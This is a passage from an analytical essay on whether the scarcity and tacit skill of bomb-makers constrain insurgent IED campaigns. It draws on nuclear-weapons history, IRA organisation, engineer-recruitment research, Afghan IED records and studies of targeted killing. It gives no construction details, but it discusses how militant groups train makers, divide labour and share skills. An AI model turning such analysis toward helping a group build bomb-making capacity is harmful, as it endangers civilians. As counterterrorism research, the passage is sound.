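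The second source is a set of interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories, in which designers insisted that computer programs had not replaced human judgement. They were well placed to know, but they had an interest in saying so, because a laboratory is harder to close if its experts can't be replaced.

The last evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. They spent much of that time producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing know-how was not the only cause of the delay. In Britain, working beside experts evidently did not make the task quick. Fuchs came to work there,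 and several other British scientists had worked on the original, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, and its design differed from the one it had tried to copy.

Dennis gives a better-controlled example. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge at Los Alamos, so neither secrecy nor a foreign setting held them back. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock down the tower holding the device. But they had chosen to try new kinds of weapon with unfamiliar materials, and experienced designers might also have failed.

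MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews suggest that skills decay without practice. American testing stopped for about three years from 1958, and as some senior staff left, the remaining designers increasingly trusted their computer programs. When testing resumed, one test showed that the programs had badly underestimated how weapons deteriorate with age. People who lose touch with practice may therefore become more confident while their judgement gets worse. The same worry returned after the Cold War, when Gusterson (2005) described laboratories trying to train young scientists to maintain weapons they could not test.

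### Replies to the argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves give three reasons not to exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. Everybody now knows that nuclear weapons are possible, which encourages anyone who tries to build one. Useful skills survive in other industries. And a crude weapon might need much less skill than the ones governments have chosen to build. On this last point, they trace how the views of Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, changed. He once argued that a small group with enough nuclear material could make a bomb with readily available equipment. He later put his name to an analysis that still described this as possible but gave far more weight to the skills such a group would need.

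According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore's secret Nth Country Experiment tested whether three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from public information. They produced a design, but the laboratory did not ask them to build it, which is the stage where most unwritten knowledge should matter.

Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme without stopping it, and he expects more early failures and higher costs. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with changes to its materials and institutions. But people who count on rebuilding quickly may be too optimistic. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle* quotes a paper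 by the policy analyst Christopher Ford, who warned that a state could find it "terribly hard to re-learn" weapons design after a long absence.

### How far this carries over to simpler weapons

The idea that know-how can die out does not apply well to improvised bombs. Dennis writes that the United States needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and had only fifty such designers at the height of the Cold War. A skill that so few people share could disappear within a generation. Improvised bombs take far less work, and people in many countries make them, so it is hard to imagine a worldwide break in practice long enough for the skill to vanish. One group could still lose all its makers, but it might find others elsewhere.

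Related experience is also far more common. Dennis observes that American physicists in the 1930s had often grown up building amateur radios, which had already taught them much of the practical electronics they needed. An ordinary population likewise includes soldiers, tradespeople and hobbyists whose experience would shorten their learning. MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about crude designs also applies more strongly, because an insurgent group can often accept a simple device with a fairly high failure rate.

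Groups can also avoid training most of their members. PCR, a method for copying DNA, once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", as Dennis puts it. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that laboratories now buy. A central bomb workshop has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because one experienced maker can supply many people who only have to place the finished device. The group then needs very few skilled people but depends heavily on them.

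Dennis's claim about delay does apply to simple bombs. Beginners probably fail more often and take longer when they have only a text to work from. Nuclear programmes took years to overcome this, but their history doesn't show whether a beginner with a simple bomb would need years, weeks or a couple of attempts.

### A manual, a distant coach and a self-taught maker

If some of the skill can only be learned through practice, a beginner with a complete and accurate manual will often fail at first and then improve with practice. Real manuals rarely allow a fair test of this, because many of them are bad. Ramsay (2016), in *'Terrorist' Use of the Internet*, writes that instructions found online are often unreliable. A failure after following a false instruction is not evidence about tacit knowledge. Ramsay adds, citing earlier research, that people struggle to put even good instructions into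 practice. But a manual's author can learn from readers' failures and fill the gaps in later versions. Over time, this should give beginners much of the relational knowledge they lack, which is knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. They would still lack whatever only practice can teach.

Ramsay's history offers indirect support for the premise. If a lack of written instructions had been holding attackers back, the Internet should have made terrorism much more common or more deadly, but he finds little sign that it did. Anarchist attacks in the late nineteenth century were similar in frequency and lethality to modern jihadist ones. The Lord's Resistance Army, a notoriously violent African rebel group, apparently never had a website. However, these comparisons cover every sort of weapon, and they could equally mean that very few people want to attack anyone, no matter how good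 the instructions are.

Unlike a manual, a coach who sends messages from a distance can answer unforeseen questions and notice when a beginner has misunderstood something, so he should be good at passing on relational knowledge. But he cannot practise for the beginner, and he may know nothing about where the beginner lives. The two also have to trust each other without meeting. Ramsay reports that Saudi intelligence and the CIA had together set up what was possibly al-Qaeda's most trusted forum in 2009.

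Islamic State and Russian intelligence services have both guided recruits remotely, but counting how many of their plots succeeded would not show whether a novice can learn to make bombs by message. A remote handler may provide money, a target or encouragement without teaching anything about bombs. If someone else built the device and the recruit only delivered it, a successful attack shows only that the group had a maker. A proper test would compare recruits who built their own devices with a coach's help against similar people who had only written instructions. Ramsay complains that researchers have made very few systematic comparisons even between plots that used the Internet and plots that did not.

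Makers can gain tacit knowledge through practice as well as from a teacher. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that even an experienced scientist sometimes needs either face-to-face instruction or a long period of trial and error to master a procedure. The Oslo bomber of 2011 shows that self-taught makers exist, but a person who works alone for months can gain the same knowledge through trial and error. Such a maker's success refutes the claim that every maker needs a teacher, but not the claim that makers need tacit knowledge.

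It would be a much bigger problem for the second premise if too many people to put down to luck had succeeded at the first attempt with a text and no practice or related experience. The data do not show whether most of the successful makers in Benda and Doctor's American cases had practised or had relevant experience. If most had, the premise holds up well, but if most had neither, tacit knowledge matters little for simple bombs.

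Trial and error also uses up materials. A beginner may learn from ten failures what a teacher would otherwise have shown him, but not if he has only enough material for one attempt. Restricting materials therefore also reduces the number of people who become skilled.

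## How scarce skilled makers are and how groups train new ones

Even if beginners lack tacit knowledge, a state gains little from this unless the people who have it are rare and slow to train, which is the third premise. Testing it means separating three quantities:

- the number of makers working for a group
- the number of people in the wider society, such as soldiers, miners, electricians and engineers, whose jobs have taught them part of the skill
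- the time it takes to turn one of these people into a maker

A group might have only five makers because nobody else could do the work or because it needed no more, so a small number does not by itself show that skilled makers are scarce.

### Makers and potential makers

The best figures are for Northern Ireland, though none is a direct count of makers. The Irish News' *What was the Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA)?* (2023) gives estimates of total membership. Horgan and Taylor (1997), in *The provisional Irish republican army*, describe the organisation in the mid-1990s, often relying on unnamed security sources. The PIRA's General Headquarters had ten departments, each with a director and four or five staff. The Engineering department developed weapons for the whole organisation.

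| Provisional IRA | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the peak, mid-1970s | 1,500 | The Irish News |
| Activists and auxiliary support at any one time afterwards | 600 to 800 | The Irish News |
| Active members at any one time | no more than a few hundred | Horgan and Taylor |
| Headquarters staff, mid-1990s | 50 to 60 | Horgan and Taylor |
| Engineering department, mid-1990s | 5 or 6 | Horgan and Taylor |

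If "a few hundred" means 300, the Engineering department was about 2 percent of the active membership. The share of makers was probably higher, because local units may have had their own. In June 1996 the security forces reportedly believed that one Dublin electrician was the IRA's main engineer. Even if only one person held the top job, others may have been able to do it.

The IRA had far more tradesmen than places in that department. *Who Were the Volunteers?* (Gill and Horgan, 2013) covers 1,240 members who had been convicted or had died on active service, and identifies the occupations of 422. More than a third of the 422 worked in construction, and 61 percent of those construction workers had a specialist trade, such as electrician, engineer, carpenter or plasterer. That comes to about 92 people, or 22 percent of the 422. Gill and Horgan suggest that recruiters may at times have looked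 for useful skills.

The figures do not establish that they did. Building work may have been common in the communities where the IRA recruited, and a plasterer has no obvious advantage in making bombs. The sample also leaves out members who were never caught, who may have included the best makers. Still, the IRA does not seem to have been short of people to train. If makers were scarce, the more likely reasons are how long training took and how few people the leadership trusted.

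For Iraq and the Palestinian territories, the evidence is mostly about potential makers. The American occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army in 2003, putting hundreds of thousands of soldiers out of work. Most soldiers, though, never learn to handle explosives. *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2009) reports that 10 of the 93 non-Islamist Palestinian militants whose university subject was known had studied engineering. Neither figure is an estimate of how many makers there were.

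Gambetta and Hertog also estimate that engineers make up, on average, about 3.5 percent of working men in the mostly Muslim countries they studied, or 2.1 percent without Singapore, where the share is unusually high. At those rates, a country with a million working men would have between 21,000 and 35,000 engineers. A resistance that needed 200 makers would have to recruit at most 1 percent of them, even if it recruited no soldiers, miners or electricians. The number of people with related skills is therefore unlikely to be the limit in any sizeable country.

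### How long training takes

Byman's estimate of many months, if not years, is not specific to bomb-makers. The ages of IRA members are the closest thing to a measurement. On average, members who planted bombs were 24.1 years old at their first known activity in that role, while bomb-makers were 29.6. The gap of five and a half years does not necessarily reflect an apprenticeship.

But Gill and Horgan found that the gap grew from two years in the first phase of the conflict, up to 1976, to twelve in the last phase, from 1995 to 1998. If the gap measured the time needed to learn the craft, it should have stayed about the same. The IRA may have come to prefer older tradesmen. Or makers may have become harder to catch, which would also widen the gap, because most members' first known activity is one that led to a conviction.

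The small gap in the early 1970s suggests that a group in a hurry can put young makers to work quickly. This may lead to more deaths, as The Independent describes "own goals" as a regular feature of the conflict in those years. Training time therefore depends partly on how many accidents and failures a group will accept. It also depends on the job, because someone who only repeats a proven design needs to know much less than the person who developed it.

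A group can gain makers quickly even if each one takes months to train. Suppose every maker can train one apprentice in six months, and the apprentice can then teach. Without losses, ten makers would become twenty after six months and eighty after eighteen. In practice, a group could not keep doubling for many years, because it would run short of safe places to teach, trustworthy apprentices or materials to practise with. But unless the state keeps removing makers, the number at the start of a conflict is a poor guide to the number two years later.

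### How lasting groups organise the skill

The IRA dealt with its shortage of specialists partly by limiting what everyone else had to know. In Horgan and Taylor's account, the Engineering department developed weapons, the Training department ran the camps, and the Quartermaster's department stored weapons and distributed them to the units that carried out attacks, which usually had about four members. New recruits learned to handle weapons, but only those chosen for bomb-making received engineering lessons. The leadership also told officers to share only the information people needed. This fits RUSI's observation that long-lived groups keep the design of devices in a separate department.

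Secrecy became more important after the IRA reorganised itself into cells in the late 1970s. Gill and Horgan write that the number of people charged with paramilitary offences fell by 465 within a year. The IRA had chosen to keep fewer, better-hidden members, so the small number of specialists in the 1990s reflects that choice as well as the difficulty of the craft. Irish police still arrested several senior figures from the Engineering department, many of them skilled technicians, but the department went on developing new weapons.

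A group may also need to solve a problem only once. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) cites case studies of innovation in terrorist groups by Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. In one example, the IRA solved a recurring technical problem and did not need a new solution for years. Inventing a solution may take rare talent, but other makers only have to copy it. If the inventor dies after teaching them, the group can still use his solution, though it loses any ideas he would have had later.

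Groups can also borrow skill from abroad, so counting the makers in one country can understate the skill available to a group. According to Trebbi and colleagues, the IRA passed detailed knowledge of bomb-making to armed groups in Colombia, Spain and the Palestinian territories. Before 2001, Pakistani factions and fighters linked to al-Qaeda attended Taliban camps in Afghanistan. Insurgents in southern Thailand modelled their devices on ones from Iraq, which Trebbi and colleagues cite as an example of learning without formal cooperation. In 1995, after 25 years of experience, the IRA was still sending some members to train in Lebanon.

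Islamic State took the division of labour much further while it governed Mosul from 2014 to 2017. Its workshops made large numbers of weapons to common specifications. A worker who repeats one step all day, and whose work an inspector checks, does not need to understand the whole device, so a few experts can direct many ordinary workers.

Standardised production weakens the third premise for groups that hold territory. But it needs buildings, regular supplies and months without interruption, which an underground cell in an occupied city would struggle to find. It also makes the group depend heavily on the people who set the standards. A workshop with many employees is also harder to hide than one person working alone.

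### Whether groups recruit engineers for their skills

If technical skill were scarce and valuable, violent groups should compete for people who have it. Engineers are indeed overrepresented in Islamist groups. Gambetta and Hertog listed 404 members of violent groups in the Muslim world and found that 78 of the 178 whose university subject was known, or 44 percent, had studied engineering, compared with about 18 percent of male students in the same countries. In a separate list of 265 extremists in the West, they knew the subject of only 22, but 13 of those were engineers.

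Gambetta and Hertog reject the idea that the groups had so many engineers because they wanted bomb-makers. They found no evidence that groups picked recruits for their technical skills, and they think personal trust mattered more. Only a few specialists make bombs, so a need for makers could not account for so many engineers. In Hamas, many of the engineers held senior management posts with no technical function. Gambetta and Hertog repeated the argument in a later book based on 497 people from 36 groups, reviewed in Reading Religion's *Engineers of Jihad*.

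The best part of Gambetta and Hertog's case is their comparison with other groups. The Provisional IRA, the Basque group ETA and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka were all very destructive, though they recruited largely from the working class and the poorly educated. Saudi militants carried out devastating bomb attacks in 2003 and 2004, although only 2 of the 20 Saudis whose field of study Gambetta and Hertog knew were engineers. European left-wing groups of the 1970s also planted bombs, but of 33 members of Germany's Red Army Faction and Italian groups such as the Red Brigades who were known to have been to university, only one was an engineer. A shared need for bomb-makers would not produce such large differences between groups.

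Gambetta and Hertog favor a combination of two other causes. Engineers in much of the Islamic world had poor prospects for their level of education, and engineering may attract people who like the order and clear answers that radical Islamist ideas also offer.

The same article contains some evidence against Gambetta and Hertog's claim that nobody recruited for skill. It quotes a British intelligence dossier that described recruiters on university campuses targeting people with technical and professional qualifications, especially in engineering and computing, and cites a similar strategy by Jemaah Islamiyah in Indonesia. Gambetta and Hertog interpret this as a search for a certain type of mind, but the recruiters may have wanted the skills. A group could easily recruit a few engineers to make bombs while many others joined for different reasons.

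The most useful finding for the third premise is that an engineering degree is neither necessary nor sufficient. Groups with few graduates made effective bombs, and groups with many engineers still left bomb-making to a few people. This could mean that makers need something a degree does not teach, but it could equally mean that groups need only a few makers. Gambetta and Hertog think that most attacks involve fairly simple technology and that good explosives are much harder to get than to use. That would support the rival view that materials are the limit, but they offer no data for it.

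### Whether attacks follow a learning curve

In factories, the time or cost of making each item tends to fall in a regular pattern as total output grows, which researchers call a learning curve or progress curve. If insurgents also learn by doing, their attacks might speed up in the same way.

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, tested this on coalition deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq up to the summer of 2010. They counted a "fatal day" whenever hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier in a province, and fitted the gaps between fatal days to this curve:

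τₙ = τ₁n⁻ᵇ

Here τ₁ is the gap between the first two fatal days, τₙ is the *n*th gap, and *b* measures how quickly the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days and *b* is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days and the twenty-fifth is 20. If *b* is zero the gaps stay the same, and if it is negative they grow.

In Afghanistan, provinces with a longer first gap tended to speed up more. The relationship was roughly linear, *b* = 0.91 log₁₀ τ₁ − 1.25, and Johnson and colleagues proposed using it to forecast later fatal days from the first gap alone. They explain the curve as a Red Queen arms race, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The insurgents adapt, the army catches up imperfectly, and the insurgents' lead grows unevenly. If that lead moved up or down at random, as if by coin toss, its typical size would grow with the square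 root of *n*, which gives a *b* of 0.5. The provinces' values were scattered around 0.5.

The method may produce some of this regularity. The equation implies that every province's curve passes through nearly the same point, a gap of about 24 days at roughly the thirteenth fatal day. Straight lines fitted to similar sets of points tend to cross near the middle of those points, because an error that raises a line's starting value also makes it steeper. Only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to fit a curve.

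The curve also provides little evidence about makers. A fatal day requires both attackers and soldiers for them to target, and the curve leaves out every bomb that failed or killed nobody. Johnson and colleagues argue that troop increases do not fit the pattern, but they acknowledge that the availability of convoys, explosives and local sympathy probably constrains attacks.

Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, found a similar curve in 10,335 attacks by 910 groups between 1968 and 2008, and they explain it without any learning. Their equation for the delay between attacks is:

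Δt ≈ e^μ k^−β

In this equation, *k* is the number of attacks so far, μ sets the initial delay and β measures the acceleration. They estimate β at 1.0, give or take 0.1, so a group's delay should halve each time its number of attacks doubles. The median delay fell from 124 days after the first attack to 35 days after the twelfth and 21 days after the twenty-fifth.

They argue that groups attack more often over time because they grow. In their simulation, the time a cell needs to prepare an attack stays about the same, but every attack attracts recruits, who form new cells that work in parallel. The group therefore attacks more often without anyone becoming more skilled. In a separate analysis of 80 groups, they found that larger groups did attack more often. Experience did not make attacks deadlier. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, compared with 5.1 for deadly attacks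 by groups with more than 100 behind them.

Clauset and Gleditsch criticise the Red Queen explanation because nobody can observe how far ahead one side is in an abstract race, whereas researchers can at least estimate how many members a group has. Their own estimates, however, give only the order of magnitude of each group's maximum size, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether a particular group grew just before it sped up.

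The sample also changes along the curve, because only 23 percent of the groups made more than ten attacks, and those that attacked frequently from the start were the most likely to get that far. The average delay could therefore fall even if individual groups barely changed. The medians also fall more slowly than a β of 1.0 implies. If delay were inversely proportional to the number of attacks, a median of 124 days would fall to about 10 by the twelfth attack, but the observed median is 35. Some of the difference arises because delays shorter than a day can't be measured in this data.

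If Clauset and Gleditsch are right, dependence on a few irreplaceable specialists did not generally stop growing groups from attacking more often. But their data combine bombs with guns and every other weapon, so a group that ran out of bomb-makers could have kept attacking more and more often by using guns. The curves are therefore weak evidence about bomb-makers, whichever explanation is correct.

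### Nine years of bombs in Afghanistan

American military records from Afghanistan are the largest body of evidence about bombs alone. Trebbi and colleagues obtained newly declassified records of 94,679 events involving improvised devices from January 2006 to November 2014.

| What happened | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The device exploded | 36,681 | 39% |
| Troops found and neutralised it after someone had planted it | 43,420 | 46% |
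| Troops found devices or materials in a cache | 14,578 | 15% |

Excluding caches, 46 percent of planted devices exploded. During these years, the United States spent roughly $4 billion a year on research and development to counter them, and from 2007 it allocated another $50 billion to vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan that could resist them. The share of devices that exploded did not fall, contrary to what Trebbi and colleagues call the naive prediction. Their simplest statistical model shows no significant trend, and another shows a small rise, from about 37 to 40 percent. The result holds when they allow for location and season.

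Coalition forces were also about as likely to suffer casualties from an explosion at the end of the period as at the beginning. Casualties per explosion rose overall, but mainly because Afghan forces, who often travelled in ordinary pickup trucks, took over from coalition troops. About three quarters of explosions that hit Afghan army units without coalition support caused casualties, compared with about half for units with it.

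Trebbi and colleagues explain the flat trend with a model in which, in each period, the insurgents invest in attack and the government invests in defence. Each side keeps part of its earlier capability and also learns from what the other has built. The insurgents' chance of success is their share of the two sides' combined capability, so if the government has three times as much, they succeed a quarter of the time. When both sides improve in proportion, the success rate stays the same. On this account, the American spending was not necessarily wasted, because more devices might have exploded without it.

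The model is consistent with the data, but the data are a weak test of it. In the two-period version that Trebbi and colleagues solve, success stays constant only if the ratio of the two sides' learning rates equals the square of the ratio of their resources. A government with ten times the insurgents' resources would have to learn from the insurgents a hundred times as readily as they learned from it. Nobody has measured these learning rates, and with other values the model would have fit a rising or falling trend just as well. Trebbi and colleagues also had no full record of which countermeasures the troops used, or where. They concede that a flat casualty rate could mean either that the insurgents improved or that the new equipment did not work.

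The 46 percent figure compares devices that exploded with devices that troops cleared, so it doesn't measure workmanship either. A cleared device may have been perfectly made but badly hidden, or a villager may have reported it. Suppose troops find half of all devices in time, and 90 percent of the rest work. Then 45 percent explode. If troops find only 10 percent in time and half of the rest work, 45 percent also explode, provided that troops later clear the failures. The two groups have the same record, even though the first has excellent makers and the second has poor ones. For the same reason, the Afghan rate is not comparable with the similar 55 percent success rate in Benda and Doctor's American cases.

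The records also omit devices that exploded with nobody nearby, some that hit civilians who did not report them, and those still in the ground. Trebbi and colleagues assume that the missing share did not change over time.

A seasonal pattern may be more informative about skill. The share of devices that exploded dipped every winter, when nearly all full-time fighters left for Pakistan. Trebbi and colleagues think this is because the most capable makers and emplacers had gone. If so, part-time fighters could not fully replace the specialists even after years of war. But the weather and military operations also changed with the season, and makers could have built devices in the autumn for others to use in January. The dip is therefore evidence that experienced people matter, but because makers and emplacers left together, it does not show which group matters more.

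The Afghan totals also allow a rough estimate of how many makers an insurgency needs. The records contain about 80,100 planted devices over 107 months, or roughly 750 a month. Planting that many would have required about 170 makers working at any one time if each built one device a week, or 750 if each built one a month. These figures are averages, so the summer fighting season would have required more, and nobody knows how much a typical maker produced. But even 750 makers would be a very small share of the men in a country with decades of guerrilla war experience.

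## What happened when states hunted bomb-makers

An insurgency that depends on a few hundred bomb-makers looks vulnerable, because a state with good intelligence can kill or capture that many people. The fourth premise of the argument from skill is that a state can do this faster than the group trains replacements. Eisenstadt (2001), in *'Preemptive Targeted Killings' As a Counterterror Tool*, made a cautious version of this case early in Israel's campaign against Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. He wrote that only a few people in those groups knew how to build the bombs, select and train the bombers, or plan the attacks. He doubted that the death of any single expert would be decisive, but he expected a sustained campaign, alongside ordinary counterterrorism, to reduce what the groups could do.

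Frankel (2011), in *The ABCs of HVT*, compared 20 campaigns of "high-value targeting" since the Second World War and agreed that removing specialists such as bomb-makers can matter, though the campaigns he studied mainly targeted leaders. Byman has since argued that the biggest effect is often that a group does less, because people who fear a strike spend their time hiding and moving. A bomb-maker in hiding builds and teaches less, even if nobody finds him.

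If a shortage of skilled bomb-makers limits improvised weapons, a group that loses bomb-makers should set off fewer bombs, or its bombs should fail more often and kill fewer people. Most studies count only attacks, so they can miss the second effect.

### The 691 people in Iraq

Troops used strikes, raids and detentions against the people behind the bombs, an approach American doctrine called "attack the network". According to Shell, JIEDDO put extra effort into supporting such operations in Iraq over 18 months, and the operations killed or captured 691 "high-value terrorists".

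That is about 38 people a month. Shell does not say how many of them were makers, and the doctrine also covered financiers and emplacers. This group was a small part of a much larger manhunt. According to Long War Journal's *From Phantom Thunder to Phantom Strike* (2007), American and Iraqi forces killed or detained almost 7,900 people in about two months from mid-June 2007, and counted 382 of them as high-value targets. That is roughly 190 high-value targets a month, five times the rate of the JIEDDO-supported operations. Unless the two counts used different standards, most high-value targets had no special connection with bombs.

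The 691 removals could have only slowed growth in the number of bomb-makers or stopped it, depending on how many of those removed were makers. For a rough calculation, suppose Iraq's insurgents had 170 makers, the lower of the two estimates for Afghanistan, and could double that number every six months if nobody interfered. They would gain about 12 percent a month, or 20 makers. If a fifth of the 38 people removed each month were makers, the insurgents would lose eight and the number of makers would keep growing. If half were makers, they would lose 19 and the number would stay roughly the same.

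The number of IED attacks in Iraq fell steeply from June 2007. By then the United States was six months into a surge that raised its troop numbers by 15 percent, and Sunni tribesmen began changing sides that same month, in what Shell calls the Awakening. The surge, the Awakening and the raids on bomb-makers could each have made the others more effective. Tribesmen who switched sides could tell the Americans where a bomb-maker lived, and the additional troops could act on the information. Even a perfect record of who died in which raid would not show how many of those raids would have happened without the informants.

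The years before the surge are a partial comparison, because the manhunt had already begun but the other two changes had not. Frankel writes that American forces regularly killed and captured commanders of al-Qaeda in Iraq from 2004 to 2006, but that this did little or nothing to slow the group's operations. In the week before they killed its leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006, there were about 950 attacks on coalition forces. Three months later there were more than 1,400 a week, and by May 2007 nearly 1,600. IED use followed a similar pattern.

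These figures are for leaders rather than bomb-makers, and they cover every armed group in the country, most of which did not answer to Zarqawi. They make it unlikely that raids alone caused the later decline, but bomb-makers may have been a larger share of the targets by 2007. JIEDDO was poorly placed to determine whether the raids contributed. Six years after JIEDDO was founded, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the organization still had no strategic goals stated as outcomes.

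### Four makers and what followed

The deaths of individual makers seem to offer a simpler test, since each has a date and a known role.

| Maker | Group | Death | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahya Ayyash | Hamas | January 1996 | Four suicide attacks within about two months, killing 48 Israelis |
| Azahari Husin | Jemaah Islamiyah, Indonesia | November 2005 | No major bombing of a Western target in Indonesia until July 2009 |
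| Zulkifli bin Hir | Jemaah Islamiyah and allied groups in the Philippines | January 2015 | Bombings in the southern Philippines continued |
| Ibrahim al-Asiri | Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, Yemen | 2017, confirmed in 2019 | The group still had not brought down an airliner, as it had failed to do before |

Hamas's attacks did not become rarer or less deadly in the weeks after Ayyash died. Byman calls the four suicide attacks that followed a staggering number for the time. They killed an average of 12 people each, more than twice the average for Hamas attacks in 2002, the group's deadliest year of the next uprising. Hamas evidently had other people who could make bombs, or bombs that Ayyash had already made. Byman also thinks the group had been holding back, and that the killing led it to use capacity it already had. Two months is too short to show whether losing Ayyash's skill weakened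 Hamas later. The Palestinian Authority arrested large numbers of Hamas members after the bombings, so the arrests could also explain any later decline.

Azahari is the best case for the premise. He was a Malaysian engineer, and the bombings associated with his network had hit Western targets in Indonesia about once a year, starting with the 2002 Bali attack that killed 202 people. After his death the bombings stopped for more than three and a half years, even though Noordin Top, the organiser he had worked with, stayed free the whole time. In July 2009 Top's followers bombed two hotels in Jakarta and killed seven people, which suggests that he found a replacement, but slowly. However, Indonesian police arrested many of the group's members in those years, and much of Jemaah Islamiyah had turned against such attacks, which may also help explain the gap.

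Zulkifli, a bomb-maker known as Marwan, lived in Mamasapano, in an area full of armed groups, and 44 Philippine police officers died in the operation that killed him. Public anger over their deaths then helped stall a law to carry out a peace agreement with the region's largest rebel movement. A bombing at a night market in Davao killed at least fourteen people the following year, and in 2017 militants held the centre of Marawi city for five months. There is no clear sign that Marwan's death made attacks rarer or less deadly, but nobody can say how many there would have been had he lived. A state cannot carry out such operations in quick succession for long if it loses dozens of officers for each bomb-maker.

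Al-Asiri's case shows almost nothing about whether hunting bomb-makers works. Western officials considered him one of the most dangerous bomb-makers alive, but the best-known plots linked to him had failed: the attempts to kill a Saudi minister in 2009, to bomb an airliner over Detroit that December, and to bomb cargo planes in 2010. Such plots were so rare that a gap after 2017 is not evidence of anything. In December 2019 a Saudi trainee linked to the group killed three people with a pistol at a naval base in Florida. Even if the group had become less able to make bombs by then, it was still involved in a deadly attack.

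All four were famous, which makes them atypical. Supporters are more likely to avenge a famous bomb-maker, and his group has had years of warning that it may lose him.

### Israel's campaign against Hamas

Israel's campaign provides a larger test because it killed many people in a short time. According to a count by the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem, cited by Byman, targeted operations killed 203 militants and 114 other people between 2000 and the end of 2005. Byman argues that the campaign worked, based on the following figures for Hamas.

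| Year | Hamas attacks | Israeli civilians killed | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 19 | 75 | 3.9 |
| 2002 | 34 | 185 | 5.4 |
| 2003 | 46 | 45 | 0.98 |
| 2004 | 202 | 67 | 0.33 |
| 2005 | 179 | 21 | 0.11 |

Attacks became much more frequent and much less deadly, as one would expect from a group with plenty of recruits but fewer and fewer experts. Boston Review, which argues against the policy, describes the same kind of recruits as newcomers who may be less experienced and technically capable but are more radical and determined.

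The later part of the decline in deaths per attack may partly reflect a change in weapons, though. Hamas attacks more than quadrupled in 2004, and Byman does not break them down by weapon. If 150 of the 202 attacks that year had been rockets or mortars that killed nobody, the other 52 would have killed an average of 1.3 people each, more than in 2003. Deaths per attack would then have fallen even if Hamas's bombs were as deadly as before. Civilian deaths rose by half between 2003 and 2004.

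Rockets cannot explain the whole decline. Frankel reports that deaths from Palestinian suicide bombings fell from 141 in 2002 to 31 in 2004 and 10 in 2005. The steepest fall in Byman's table, between 2002 and 2003, also came before the jump in attacks. But in the spring of 2002 Israel had also begun large military incursions into Palestinian towns, which led to many arrests and much better intelligence. In 2003 it completed the northern part of its barrier around the West Bank, and the number of Israelis killed by attackers from that area fell sharply. Byman acknowledges both causes and argues that the barrier and Israel's targeted killings reinforced each other, since only sophisticated attackers could get past the barrier and the targeted killings left fewer of them.

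Eisenstadt's assessment shows how easy it is to conclude too early that a group has lost skill. Writing at the end of August 2001, when Israel had killed about three dozen people, he pointed to several foiled or botched attacks that month as signs that experienced planners were running short. In one of them, the bomber frightened a café's customers before his device went off, which gave them time to flee, but the mistake was his and the bomb itself worked. Eisenstadt did not mention the 9 August bombing of a Jerusalem pizzeria, which killed fifteen people, and Hamas's deadliest year followed his assessment.

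In *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?*, Hafez and Hatfield compared about 151 targeted killings between November 2000 and June 2004, week by week, with Palestinian attacks of every kind, including those Israel foiled. One of their four hypotheses, that a group that loses skilled people will carry out fewer or less successful attacks, closely resembles the argument from skill. They found no meaningful effect. Killings, military incursions and the intensity of Israeli operations together explained at most 7 percent of the variation in Palestinian violence and barely predicted the success rate of attacks.

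The test was poorly suited to finding a slow loss of skill. Hafez and Hatfield analysed changes over time rather than levels, which is a standard way to avoid treating two unrelated trends as cause and effect. But this method also removes any steady downward trend, which is how the gradual exhaustion of a group's makers would appear. They looked no further than four weeks ahead, whereas replacing a maker may take months. They also counted an attack as successful if it went ahead and was not intercepted, so their success rate measures interception, not whether bombs worked. That rate fell substantially during the uprising, and they suggested that barriers, intelligence and other defences were a more promising explanation than the killings.

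Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, focused on suicide attacks and deaths and got a different answer. Fewer Israelis were killed in the first week after a targeted killing. The fall was largest for deaths caused by attackers from the district where the targeted killing took place, which is hard to explain by greater vigilance across Israel and suggests that the local cell was disrupted. But a week is short, and the cell's remaining members may only have gone into hiding.

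Hafez and Hatfield also found some evidence that the pace of killing matters. Palestinians attempted more suicide attacks, whether or not anyone died, as targeted killings rose from none to one or two a month, but attempts fell at higher rates. This fits Byman's claim that a slow campaign fails and a fast one works. Israel averaged about three and a half targeted killings a month during the study period, which required a dense network of informants and aircraft almost constantly overhead. Few states could match that pace against people they cannot arrest.

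Arresting a bomb-maker may work better than killing him. Byman reports that Israeli officials prefer arrest because a prisoner can lead them to others. Jaeger and Paserman cite research by Kaplan and colleagues that found killings increased the number of potential Palestinian attackers, while preventive arrests reduced it.

### Killings and bombs in Northern Ireland

Two studies of the Provisional IRA come closer to testing the premise because they count bombings separately from other attacks. In *Counterterrorism Killings and Provisional IRA Bombings, 1970-1998*, Gill, Piazza and Horgan (2016) found that operations that killed only IRA members had little or no effect on the number of bombings, while those that also killed civilians were followed by more bombings, including more that deliberately targeted civilians.

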